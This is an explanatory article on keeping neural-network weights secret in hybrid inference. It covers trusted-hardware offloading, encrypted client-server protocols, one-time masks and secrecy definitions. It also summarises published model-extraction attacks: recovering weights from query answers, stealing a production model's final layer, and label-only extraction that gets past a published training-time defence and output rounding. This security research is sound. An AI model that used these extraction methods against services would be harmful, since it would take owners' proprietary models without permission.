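# Information-theoretic and computational security for neural-network weights in hybrid inference

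## What hybrid inference is and whom the weights are kept from

Hybrid inference splits a neural network's computation between two parties, or combines two kinds of cryptography, so that most of the work happens where it is most efficient while some secret stays protected. Here the secret is the network's weights, the numbers learned in training. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), which presents a protocol from Microsoft, notes that the computing behind one large language model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so whoever paid for it has reason to keep others from copying the weights.

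Yet owners have reasons to run models on hardware they do not control. Serving everyone from a secure cloud is expensive, and a model on the user's phone or laptop can answer faster and keeps the user's data on the device. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works on the security of such deployments and found that half of the proposed defences address model theft.

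### The arithmetic of a layer

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, the activation of the layer before it, multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. In symbols,

$$a_i = \sigma(W_i\,a_{i-1}),$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the incoming activation, $W_i$ the weights of layer $i$, $\sigma$ the non-linear function and $a_0$ the input to the whole model. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. (Without some such function the stack would collapse into one big matrix.)

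Nearly all the computation is in the multiplication. A matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns takes $m \times n$ multiplications per input vector, while $\sigma$ is applied only once to each number. One matrix in LLaMA-3 8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, is 14,336 by 4,096 (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*). Multiplying by a matrix of this size takes about 59 million multiplications for every token (a word or piece of a word) in every layer, while the non-linear step that feeds it processes 14,336 numbers.

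Counts for whole models are similar. For the language model GPT-2, on a text of 8,192 tokens, *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) reports that matrix multiplications make up 99.43% of all arithmetic operations. Softmax, the non-linear function that turns a list of scores into proportions, accounts for 0.56%. These counts understate the share of time spent on softmax, because modern GPUs compute exponentials much more slowly than they multiply. By the same paper's estimate, softmax's exponentials take roughly half as long as the matrix multiplications inside an attention block.

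Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, sort the operations of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, by how much computation they need and whether they use proprietary weights. The products between tokens inside attention need a lot of computation but use no weights. Normalisation and activation functions need little computation and hold none of the valuable weights. Multiplying by the large weight matrices takes a lot of computation and uses the valuable weights. An owner who wants to offload this work therefore has to hand over something made from those weights, which creates the security problem.

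### Offloading to an untrusted machine

In the offloading arrangement, a trusted party keeps the secret and an untrusted party does most of the multiplying. The trusted party may be a server that the model's owner controls or a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading its contents. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are the usual examples of TEEs. With a TEE, the untrusted party is the rest of the same device, mainly its GPU.

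*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) pioneered the pattern. It kept the non-linear steps in an SGX enclave, sent every matrix multiplication to a GPU beside it, and got between 4 and 20 times the throughput of running everything in the enclave. The enclave concealed the user's input but not the weights, which the host machine knew. In *SpliTEE* (2026), a TEE on the provider's server likewise shields users' prompts from the provider, which can watch its own GPUs. Hybrid systems therefore differ in what they hide and from whom, and a reader has to get this from each paper's threat model, which states what the attacker can do.

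Designs that keep the weights secret take two approaches. SLIP splits each protected matrix into a sum, $W = W^{\mathcal{C}} + W^{\mathcal{D}}$. The trusted party, Charlie, keeps $W^{\mathcal{C}}$, which is small and requires little computation but holds most of the value. The untrusted party, David, gets $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ and does most of the arithmetic. Other designs apply a secret transformation to all of $W$ and release the obfuscated weights to the GPU. The TEE then undoes the transformation on the GPU's output.

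The adversary is whoever controls the untrusted machine, often its lawful owner. Refael and colleagues assume this person has unlimited physical access, full administrator rights, knowledge of the architecture and the protocol, and freedom to send queries. The adversary also receives the model's input and final output. In Zhou and colleagues' threat model, the device owner records every array of numbers that enters or leaves the trusted execution environment (TEE), knows which public model the company started from, and has a little labelled data, typically under 1% of the original training set. This attacker needs only a surrogate model, an imitation with comparable accuracy, rather than the exact weights.

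A party's view is everything it sees during a protocol, including its stored data and the messages it receives. A claim of secrecy is about what that view reveals. Both papers assume that the attacker cannot access the trusted party.

### A client and a server

The other arrangement called hybrid combines two kinds of cryptography. A server holds the weights, a client holds the input, and neither wants to show the other what it has.

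Homomorphic encryption lets a party compute on data without decrypting it. Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking pieces. In the two-party form that *SecMoE* (2026) uses, the holder of a number $x$ draws a uniformly random number $r$, gives $r$ to the other party and keeps $x - r$, with all arithmetic modulo a fixed number. Either share alone is a random number, and the two shares add up to $x$.

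Each technique is good at what the other does badly. According to *CryptoGen* (2026), homomorphic encryption can carry out an entire layer's multiplication on the server without any back-and-forth, but it can only approximate functions such as softmax with polynomials. Computing jointly on shares handles those functions well, but needs so much communication that it is far slower for the linear algebra. Hence the division of labour, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *OptiPrime*, set out for a single layer:

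1. The client and the server start with shares of the activation $X$. The client encrypts its share and sends it over.
2. The server adds its own share under the encryption. It now has an encryption of $X$ that it cannot read.
3. The server multiplies this by its weights $W$ and subtracts a random mask $R$.
4. The client decrypts the result and finds $WX - R$, while the server keeps $R$. These are shares of the layer's output, and the two parties compute the non-linear function on them together before the next layer begins.

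The client is the adversary from which the weights must be protected. The server is also an adversary, but it is after the client's input. The client holds its input, the decryption key, its own shares and, at the end, the model's answer. The weights never leave the server, so the client does not hold them even in disguised or partial form. It does know the architecture, which *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) and Yu and colleagues treat as known to both sides. Some faster designs also let the client see activations in shuffled order, as *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes. This reduces the number of message rounds in non-linear layers, which usually take dozens where linear layers take two.

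The server here does the heavy multiplication under encryption, so the owner of the weights saves no computation. Even after Yu and colleagues sped it up, one pass through ResNet-50, a mid-sized image classifier, took 14.6 seconds. People accept the extra computation and time because the method keeps each side's secrets from the other.

### Parties that follow the rules and parties that do not

Most of these systems assume something about how the parties will behave. An honest-but-curious party ("semi-honest" in much of the literature) follows the protocol but studies everything it sees. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol.

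*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) showed that an attacker can extract weights from client–server protocols whose guarantee covers only honest-but-curious clients. A client that alters its own shares can shift the hidden activations without the server being able to detect it, and the effect on the final answers gives information about the weights. Against a ResNet-18 service that returned only class labels, the attack recovered weights at fewer than 50 queries each on average, with an average error below 0.03%. The protocols' security proofs were correct but did not cover a client that alters its shares. Chen and Fan point to protocols that do, by authenticating the shares, and describe the overhead as shrinking.

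*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), the formal companion to SLIP, gives one protocol for each kind of David. In the protocol for a malicious David, Charlie tests David's answers against secret random vectors and aborts if a test fails.

### Why a plain split fails

Suppose an owner splits the weights as SLIP does and takes no further precaution. Charlie sends David the activation $a_{i-1}$, and David returns $W^{\mathcal{D}} a_{i-1}$. Charlie adds $W^{\mathcal{C}} a_{i-1}$, applies $\sigma$ to get $a_i$, and sends $a_i$ to David as the input to the next layer. David never receives $W^{\mathcal{C}}$ directly, but does see both $a_{i-1}$ and $a_i$.

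The layer is not secure, because David has seen both its input and its output. Refael and colleagues consider the worst case for the owner, in which $\sigma$ leaves the numbers unchanged or David can invert it. Then $a_i = W_i a_{i-1}$ is a set of linear equations in which only the weights are unknown.

For example, suppose one row of the matrix holds two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The input $(1, 2)$ produces 8 and the input $(3, 1)$ produces 9, so $w_1 + 2w_2 = 8$ and $3w_1 + w_2 = 9$. The only solution is $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 3$. A real row has thousands of weights and needs as many independent inputs, but every token a language model processes supplies another one. David already knows $W^{\mathcal{D}}$, so he subtracts it from the recovered matrix to get Charlie's part.

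Hiding the weights therefore requires hiding the activations too. SLIP hides the activations with a one-time mask, a fresh random vector that Charlie adds before sending them and whose effect Charlie later removes. The mask $R$ in the client–server arrangement serves the same purpose.

### Why owners do not use something simpler

The alternative is to run the whole model inside the TEE, but on phones and older PCs it does not fit. Saini and colleagues list 128 MB of protected memory for the first version of SGX and 16 to 64 MB for TrustZone, while the LLaMA-3 matrix above needs 224 MB in the 32-bit form that masked arithmetic requires. Running the model there is also slow. Multiplying by that one matrix on the processor inside the enclave took them more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token across the model's 32 layers.

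These limits no longer apply everywhere. Confidential virtual machines, which extend the TEE to an entire virtual computer, can use terabytes of memory, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs extend the protection to the GPU, according to *OTRO* (2026). In the tests of *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion weights lost under 10% of their throughput inside the TEEs of Intel CPUs, and Nvidia's H100 GPU lost 4 to 8% in confidential mode. These losses are relative to the same hardware without protection, and a CPU may still be too slow for a large model. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, judges that protected CPUs lack the memory bandwidth for models of 70 billion weights, which need protected GPUs. The same survey describes TZ-LLM, a system for phones that works within TrustZone's small memory by decrypting the model layer by layer as it runs.

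So the speed argument for hybrid inference has become weak for a provider that can rent confidential GPUs. It is still fair for consumer devices and for accelerators without a confidential mode. Zhou and colleagues study that setting and put confidential GPUs out of scope.

Cryptographic program obfuscation would remove the need for a trusted party. It scrambles a program so that it still computes the same function but hides its contents, so an owner could in principle publish the scrambled model. (So-called obfuscated weights come from transformations that need much less computation and don't provide this guarantee.) Program obfuscation, however, takes too much computation and storage to be practical. Both SLIP papers cite an estimate from *Implementing Token-Based Obfuscation under (Ring) LWE* (Chen, Genise and colleagues, 2018) for a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all ones.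 Obfuscating it takes 23.5 minutes, the result fills 11.6 GB, and each evaluation takes 77 seconds.

The field has progressed since that old estimate, but not far enough. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) removed one of the main bottlenecks but report that decryption is still the main computational burden. The roadmap of *Machina iO*, a project of the Ethereum Foundation's PSE, listed obfuscation at 64 bits or more as a focus for 2026 and stood at 10% complete. One layer of LLaMA-3 8B, with its tens of millions of multiplications, is far beyond that scale.

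### What to ask of a claim

To judge a published claim that a hybrid system keeps its weights secret, a reader can first ask what an attacker would learn from black-box access alone, by sending inputs and reading outputs. Neither arrangement prevents that, as Refael and colleagues acknowledge for SLIP. The next question is whether the guarantee holds against unlimited computing power or only against an attacker who cannot solve some hard mathematical problem. The proof's assumptions also need checking one by one, since a theorem about SLIP assumes that $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ is harmless to expose, and a theorem about encrypted inference may assume that the client follows the rules. The randomness needs checking too, because a mask protects an activation only if it is uniformly random and never reused, and a device under time pressure has to produce a great many masks. Finally, a proof covers a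 protocol's messages but not the timing or power draw of the chip that runs it. Jain and colleagues list side-channel attacks and weak randomness among the threats that a real deployment of their protocol would still have to address.

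## What ordinary queries to a model already reveal

If a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by its own weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant, anyone who can query it can learn all of its parameters with 1,001 queries. The attacker sends all zeros to get the constant, then sets one input at a time to 1 and subtracts the constant to get each weight. Even a flawless protocol would not prevent this, because the attacker uses only the answers that the service exists to give.

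No inference protocol can hide what the model's answers reveal, so keeping the weights secret means that the untrusted party learns nothing beyond what it could learn from black-box access. Refael and colleagues use this standard in SLIP. They call a decomposition safe if an attacker who holds the exposed weights and can query the model can copy it only about as well as an attacker who can only query it. They call the protocol secure if no efficient test can distinguish the untrusted party's view of the protocol from a record of ordinary queries.

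The guarantee for encrypted inference has the same limit. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov observed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) that work on encrypted inference often assumes a model's answers leak little about its weights, and showed that the answers of some small networks leak practically everything about them.

### Four things an attacker might want

Model extraction means building a copy or close imitation of a model without access to its weights. An attacker can aim for any of four results:

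- Exact weights: the very numbers the owner stores.
- Functional equivalence: a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input.
- Fidelity: a copy that makes the same predictions as the original on some kind of input, mistakes included.
- Task accuracy: a model that does the same job well, whether or not it agrees with the original.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, credit this way of sorting attacks to a 2020 paper by Jagielski and colleagues.

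Queries alone cannot reveal a model's exact weights. A neuron is one row of a weight matrix together with the ReLU that follows it, and real layers usually also add a constant to each row's result. If the owner doubled a neuron's incoming weights and constant and halved its outgoing weights, every answer would stay the same. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their outgoing weights, would also leave every answer unchanged. An attacker can therefore find the weights only up to changes of this kind, but this gives the owner little protection, because the rescaled or reordered copy computes exactly the same function.

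Functional equivalence is the most that queries can achieve, and in practice attackers settle for an approximate version. By Carlini and colleagues' definition, a copy $g$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent to the original $f$ on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x\in S}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

This means the two outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs. The choice of $S$ matters a lot, because a copy may match the original on random noise and fail on photographs.

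Fidelity and task accuracy are easier goals for an attacker, who can train a surrogate on the model's answers without looking for the weights. Tests of obfuscated weights measure success by the accuracy of such a surrogate, but a good score does not mean that the attacker has the weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) explains why two networks can agree in their predictions without sharing parameters.

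### Why the answers contain the weights

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If you move the input along a straight line and plot the output, the graph consists of straight segments joined at kinks, and at each kink some neuron switches on or off.

Suppose a network has a single neuron and computes $f(x_1,x_2)=4\max(0,\,2x_1+3x_2-6)$. The output is zero until the neuron turns on, then rises by 8 for each unit of $x_1$ and by 12 for each unit of $x_2$. The change in slope at the kink gives the ratio of the two incoming weights, 2 to 3, and the position of the kink gives the constant. The attacker can't tell an outgoing weight of 4 with incoming weights $(2,3)$ and constant $-6$ from an outgoing weight of 1 with incoming weights $(8,12)$ and constant $-24$, but both networks compute the same function.

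In a larger network, many neurons contribute to the slope at once, but only one of them changes at a typical kink, so the difference between the slopes on either side isolates that neuron. An attacker who has the first layer can compute its activations and recover the second layer the same way. Carlini and colleagues compare this with attacks on ciphers, and note that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen inputs, whereas nobody designs neural networks to withstand them.

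### What attackers have recovered

Carlini and colleagues' largest target was a handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters, trained on the standard MNIST dataset. They recovered it in about three million queries and under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most $2^{-25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. They assumed an attacker who knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input and sees the raw output, which the model computes in 64-bit arithmetic.

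Their method did not scale to deep networks, because finding the sign of each weight took time exponential in the number of neurons. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for the signs and reported results for a network of eight hidden layers with 256 neurons each, about 1.2 million parameters. They assumed the absolute values of the weights were already known. According to Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, the step that recovers those values failed beyond the third layer in later tests.

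Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 in queries (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). That layer is a matrix that multiplies the model's last activation, 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in these models, to produce a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. Because all the scores depend on so few numbers, an attacker who collects enough scores can work out the size of the activation and then the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. The attack recovered only one of the models' many layers and required access to the scores. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

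Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues were then the first to fully recover deep networks from queries alone in polynomial time, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. In 2026 Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, recovered small convolutional networks, the usual design for images, without knowing their architecture. They worked out each layer's shape from the pattern of zeros and repeated values in the recovered vectors, which took no queries beyond those needed to recover the weights.

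Other work has reduced the amount of output an attacker needs. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) lists five kinds of answer a service can give: the winning label alone, the label with its score, the top few scores, all the scores, or the raw output. Earlier work had described returning only the label as a defence against functionally equivalent extraction. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) showed that, in principle, this does not prevent such extraction. It used labels alone to recover every neuron of four small trained networks, except those that never or almost never switch on.

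| Attack | Network | Output seen | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 hidden layer of 128 neurons | Raw numbers | 3 million |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | 8 hidden layers of 8 neurons (MNIST) | Raw numbers | 300 million |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | Small convolutional network, architecture unknown | Raw numbers | 1.5 million |
| Ito and colleagues | 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons | Label only | 5 billion |
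| Ito and colleagues | 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | Label only | 106 billion |

### What still limits weight recovery

Depth increases the number of queries an attack needs far more than size does. The eight-layer network has about a fifteenth of the parameters of the 2020 one and took a hundred times as many queries. Recovering each layer depends on the layers recovered before it, so errors accumulate. When Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues doubled the width to 16 neurons, the attack stalled at the seventh layer. Even where the attack succeeded and recovered more than 99% of the weights that affect the output, the copy was accurate on only about 73% of the input space. A few missing weights can make many outputs wrong, so the share of weights recovered is not enough to judge how accurate a copy is.

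In the label-only setting, two extra layers multiplied the query count by about 20. The copies made by Ito and colleagues gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of inputs, but those inputs were random noise, not images of digits. The copies lack neurons that almost never switch on for noise. Those neurons may switch on for real digits, so the copies may match the originals less often on digits. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that neurons that are always on can make the earlier label-only attack infeasible, and proposed a way around them. Ito and colleagues found no such neurons in their four networks, so they didn't need it.

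Precision is another obstacle to these attacks, which typically need 64-bit arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) judges that they do not apply to its larger convolutional models, which run in 16 bits. The attacks also require changing inputs by tiny amounts, which an attacker cannot do with a chatbot because it takes tokens from a fixed list.

Carlini and colleagues thought their attack had only one fundamental assumption, that the activation function is piecewise linear. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) largely removed this limit by extending weight recovery to smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models. These functions are nearly linear outside a narrow region.

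*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovers all the parameters of networks with smooth activations. Cryptographic protocols usually compute modulo a fixed number, so a value that grows too large wraps around and puts a sudden jump into an otherwise smooth output. The attack uses these jumps, and it needs much lower precision than earlier attacks did. The protected version of a model can therefore reveal more through its answers than the plain version, so a fair baseline has to use the protected one.

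Still, the largest network in the table has about 100,000 parameters, and LLaMA-3 8B has 80,000 times as many. In attacks on bigger models, the attacker usually has more than black-box access, like the tampering client in SEEK. In Biswas and colleagues' experiments, the attacker also sees gradients and hidden activations. It's worth checking for such extra access before counting a paper as evidence of what ordinary queries reveal.

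### Imitation by training on the answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It aims for task accuracy and avoids most of the obstacles above, because the imitator chooses its own architecture, sends ordinary queries and needs no unusual precision. The resulting weights look nothing like the original's, but the imitator gets some of the ability that made the original valuable.

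In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported large-scale campaigns of this kind, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese labs, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini.

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US models. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* adds that the agencies accept distillation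 as a legitimate research technique but object to its use to take restricted capabilities from US models.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The figures in this dispute come from the companies that say they were copied and from their government. The advisory's charge, as quoted by CyberScoop, is extraction of "proprietary functionalities and capabilities". That describes imitation, which a protocol that hides weights would not have prevented.

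### What stands in an attacker's way

Rate limits work well against weight recovery and poorly against distillation. At 1,000 queries a second, the label-only attack on the six-layer network would take more than three years. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges come to fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary customer might use in a few weeks. The weight-recovery papers mostly assume unlimited queries, so this comparison is calculated rather than tested.

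Rounding a model's outputs can stop a known extraction attack, but it doesn't guarantee protection against later ones. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, an MIT student project by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tested this defense on tiny networks. Without rounding, the 2020 attack worked in eight of nine runs. Rounding to 32 bits made it fail in all nine, and changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion. The students then adapted the attack to use larger steps, and it succeeded again on networks with one hidden layer unless the outputs were rounded to about 16 bits, which still changes them by only about five parts in a million. However, a preliminary run on a network with two hidden layers gave a usable copy even at 8 bits, though the students counted any copy with an average error below 50% as usable, which is generous to the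 attacker.

Changing how models are trained has worked no better. TraintoDefend, presented in 2025 as the first dedicated defence against weight recovery, trains neurons to have similar weights so that they switch on together and obscure each other's kinks. Existing attacks could not recover the weights within 48 hours. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the kinks could still be measured, and that the defence had mainly disrupted the step in which the attacker sorts measurements by neuron. A better sorting rule raised recovery of the protected first layer from 0% to 100% on six small MNIST networks. The paper did not test rate limits, query filtering or monitoring, which are outside its setting.

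In principle, a provider could easily detect weight recovery, because the attack uses inputs unlike anything a camera or a customer would produce. Distillation queries are harder to distinguish from ordinary questions. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, has argued that detection will improve and that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up. In hybrid inference, however, a server that computes on encrypted inputs can count queries but cannot read them, so it cannot tell when they are unusual.

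None of these measures comes with a proof, and Refael and colleagues do not offer one for SLIP either. They point out that extraction through queries exploits the intended use of a service, so it can be used against a model on hardware of any security level.

### Why the baseline has to come from the model

How much protection a perfect protocol adds therefore depends on the model. It adds no protection for the 1,000-weight linear model, and it delays extraction of a small MNIST classifier that returns raw outputs by perhaps a day. For a large language model, it adds a great deal of protection for the weights and much less for the abilities.

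SLIP's definition of safety does not distinguish these cases. If queries alone give a full copy, then a decomposition that gives David every weight counts as safe, because the weights add nothing to what he could already get. For the definition to be informative, the model's owner has to measure and publish how good a copy an attacker can get from queries alone, under the output format and query limit of the real deployment. Refael and colleagues sensibly suggest limiting the attacker to much less computation than training the model again from scratch would take.

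## Reading the guarantee: perfect, statistical and computational secrecy

Cryptographers make the black-box standard precise by asking whether someone without the secret could have fabricated everything the untrusted party sees.

### The view and the simulator

According to *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, a textbook on computing jointly over private data, a party's view includes its own data, the random numbers it draws and the messages it receives. When several dishonest parties cooperate, the adversary has all their views. In SLIP, David's view contains the weights $W^{\mathcal{D}}$ that he stores, the masked activations that Charlie sends him, and the model's input and output.

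Secrecy is hard to define by listing what David must not find out, such as the value of a weight, its sign or the average of a layer, because nobody can tell when the list is complete. The textbook calls such a definition a "laundry list". *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), which presents a scheme for hiding prompts from a GPU, defines the attacker's goal as recovering sensitive content such as names, dates and passwords. That leaves open whether the scheme has failed if the attacker learns only what a prompt is about.

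The usual definition of security compares two worlds. In the ideal world, a trusted third party collects the inputs, computes the answer and hands it out, so nobody learns anything else. In the real world, the parties run the protocol. The protocol is secure if an attacker in the ideal world could achieve anything that an attacker can achieve in the real one.

To prove this, a cryptographer writes a simulator, an algorithm that must produce a fake view using only what David may know, which for SLIP is the model's input, its output and $W^{\mathcal{D}}$. If no test can distinguish the fake view from the real one, David could have run the simulator himself and worked out anything he learns from Charlie's messages without seeing them. Lindell's (2017) tutorial *How To Simulate It* describes simulation as the idea behind the standard definitions of secure encryption, zero-knowledge proofs and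 secure joint computation.

The plain split of the weights fails this test because Charlie sends David the true activations. A simulator cannot compute them, since they depend on Charlie's weights as well as David's.

A full definition also compares the honest party's output in the two worlds. Without this comparison, a protocol could satisfy the definition by hiding every input and still give the honest party a wrong answer, as Escudero explains in *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation*.

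### Perfect secrecy and the one-time mask

Views are random, because the parties draw random numbers, so the test compares two probability distributions. Secrecy is perfect if they are identical:

$$\Pr[\text{Real}=v]=\Pr[\text{Sim}=v]\quad\text{for every possible view } v.$$

No computer, however fast, can tell identical distributions apart.

The one-time mask achieves this. Let all arithmetic be modulo 7, so that only the numbers 0 to 6 exist and $5+4$ gives 2. Charlie has a secret number, draws a mask from 0 to 6 with equal probabilities, and sends David the sum. For two possible secrets, David would see:

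| Secret | Mask 0 | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Mask 4 | Mask 5 | Mask 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each row contains every number exactly once, so David sees each number with probability 1/7 whatever the secret is. The simulator therefore only has to pick one of the seven numbers uniformly at random. If David sees a 4, the secret may be 2 with a mask of 2, or 5 with a mask of 6, and Charlie was equally likely to draw either mask. If David was 90% sure beforehand that the secret was 2 and not 5, he is still 90% sure after seeing the 4.

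An activation is a vector, and Charlie masks each entry with its own random number. Yang, Liu and Yao (2026), in *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference*, write the general rule as

$$\Pr[A-M=z\mid A=a,\;V=v]=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\quad\text{for every } z,$$

where $A$ is the secret, $M$ the mask, $\mathcal{G}$ the set of possible values and $V$ everything the other party has already seen. The rule holds only if the mask is independent of $V$. Using a mask twice breaks this condition, because the difference between the two masked values is then the difference between the two secrets. According to a comparison by Saini and colleagues, two other designs for protecting weights, ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard, mask their activations as SLIP does.

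### Statistical secrecy

Secrecy gets worse if a programmer excludes the mask 0 because it sends the secret unchanged. A secret of 2 can then never be sent as 2, so if David sees a 2, he knows the secret isn't 2.

The statistical distance measures how much worse. It adds up the differences between the two distributions and halves the total:

$$\Delta=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\big|\Pr[\text{Real}=v]-\Pr[\text{Sim}=v]\big|.$$

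In the example, six numbers have probability 1/6 instead of 1/7, and one has probability 0 instead of 1/7, so $\Delta = 1/7$. The best test identifies the source of a view with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Delta$, which is 4/7 here, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

Secrecy is statistical if $\Delta\le 2^{-\sigma}$ for a chosen statistical security parameter $\sigma$. Like perfect secrecy, it holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Both count as information-theoretic security, and some authors use "information-theoretic", "statistical" and "unconditional" interchangeably, so these terms alone do not show whether a paper has proved perfect or statistical secrecy.

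Masks that do not wrap around give statistical secrecy at best. If Charlie adds a uniformly random integer between 0 and $\lambda-1$ in ordinary arithmetic, the statistical distance between the masked versions of two secrets $a$ and $b$ is $|a-b|/\lambda$, provided $\lambda > |a-b|$. Hiding a 16-bit number to within a distance of $2^{-40}$ therefore takes a mask of about 56 bits.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) proves a similar bound for vectors of real numbers. The paper's system, Talaria, hides users' prompts from the cloud that runs the model. The bound assumes that each entry of a vector has an independent mask, but Talaria makes each row of $d$ mask entries from fewer than $d$ random numbers and a matrix that the cloud knows. Those entries cannot all be independent, so the bound does not cover Talaria's masks.

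The usual values of $\sigma$ are 40 and 80. With $\sigma=40$, the chance of failure is about one in a trillion. That is enough for many purposes because the attacker often gets only one try per run, and computation beforehand doesn't improve the odds, however fast the computer.

But the acceptable failure probability depends on the number of runs. Suppose each masked layer fails with probability $2^{-40}$, and a million devices each produce 10,000 tokens a day with a 32-layer model. Together they run 320 billion masked layers a day, so one would fail about every three and a half days. One failure might reveal no more than a single activation, but a failure probability of $2^{-80}$ is safer for a fleet of this size.

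### Computational secrecy and short seeds

Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages, which roughly means that the key must be at least as long as the message. To see why, suppose Charlie uses only the masks 0, 1 and 2 in the example modulo 7. If David sees a 4, he knows the secret is 4, 3 or 2 and can rule out the other four numbers.

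Meeting this condition for a language model requires many random numbers. The input to the LLaMA-3 8B matrix described earlier has 14,336 numbers, so its mask takes 57 kilobytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Over 32 layers, that is 1.8 megabytes per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore uses 1.8 gigabytes of random numbers, counting only this one matrix in each layer.

A pseudorandom generator avoids this. It is a fixed algorithm that stretches a short random seed, typically 128 or 256 bits, into a stream as long as needed. The trusted party keeps the seed and computes the masks from it.

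The secrecy is no longer perfect. There are $2^{458{,}752}$ possible masks for the matrix input above, and a 128-bit seed can produce at most $2^{128}$ of them. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed and see which ones give plausible activations. What remains is computational secrecy, which requires that every efficient algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\text{Real})=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\text{Sim})=1]\big|\le\nu(\kappa).$$

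The left side is the advantage of $\mathcal{A}$, a test that outputs 1 or 0 to classify a view as real or simulated. If it outputs 1 for 60% of real views and 50% of simulated ones, its advantage is 0.1. "Efficient" means that its running time is at most polynomial in $\kappa$, the computational security parameter. For a generator, $\kappa$ is the length of the seed. The function $\nu$ is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below $1/p(\kappa)$ for every polynomial $p$.

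Masks from a good generator are often an acceptable replacement for truly random ones. If an efficient attack learned something from them that it could not learn from truly random masks, the attack could be used to tell the generator's output from random numbers, so the generator would not be a good one. Trying all 128-bit seeds at a billion billion per second would take more than ten trillion years.

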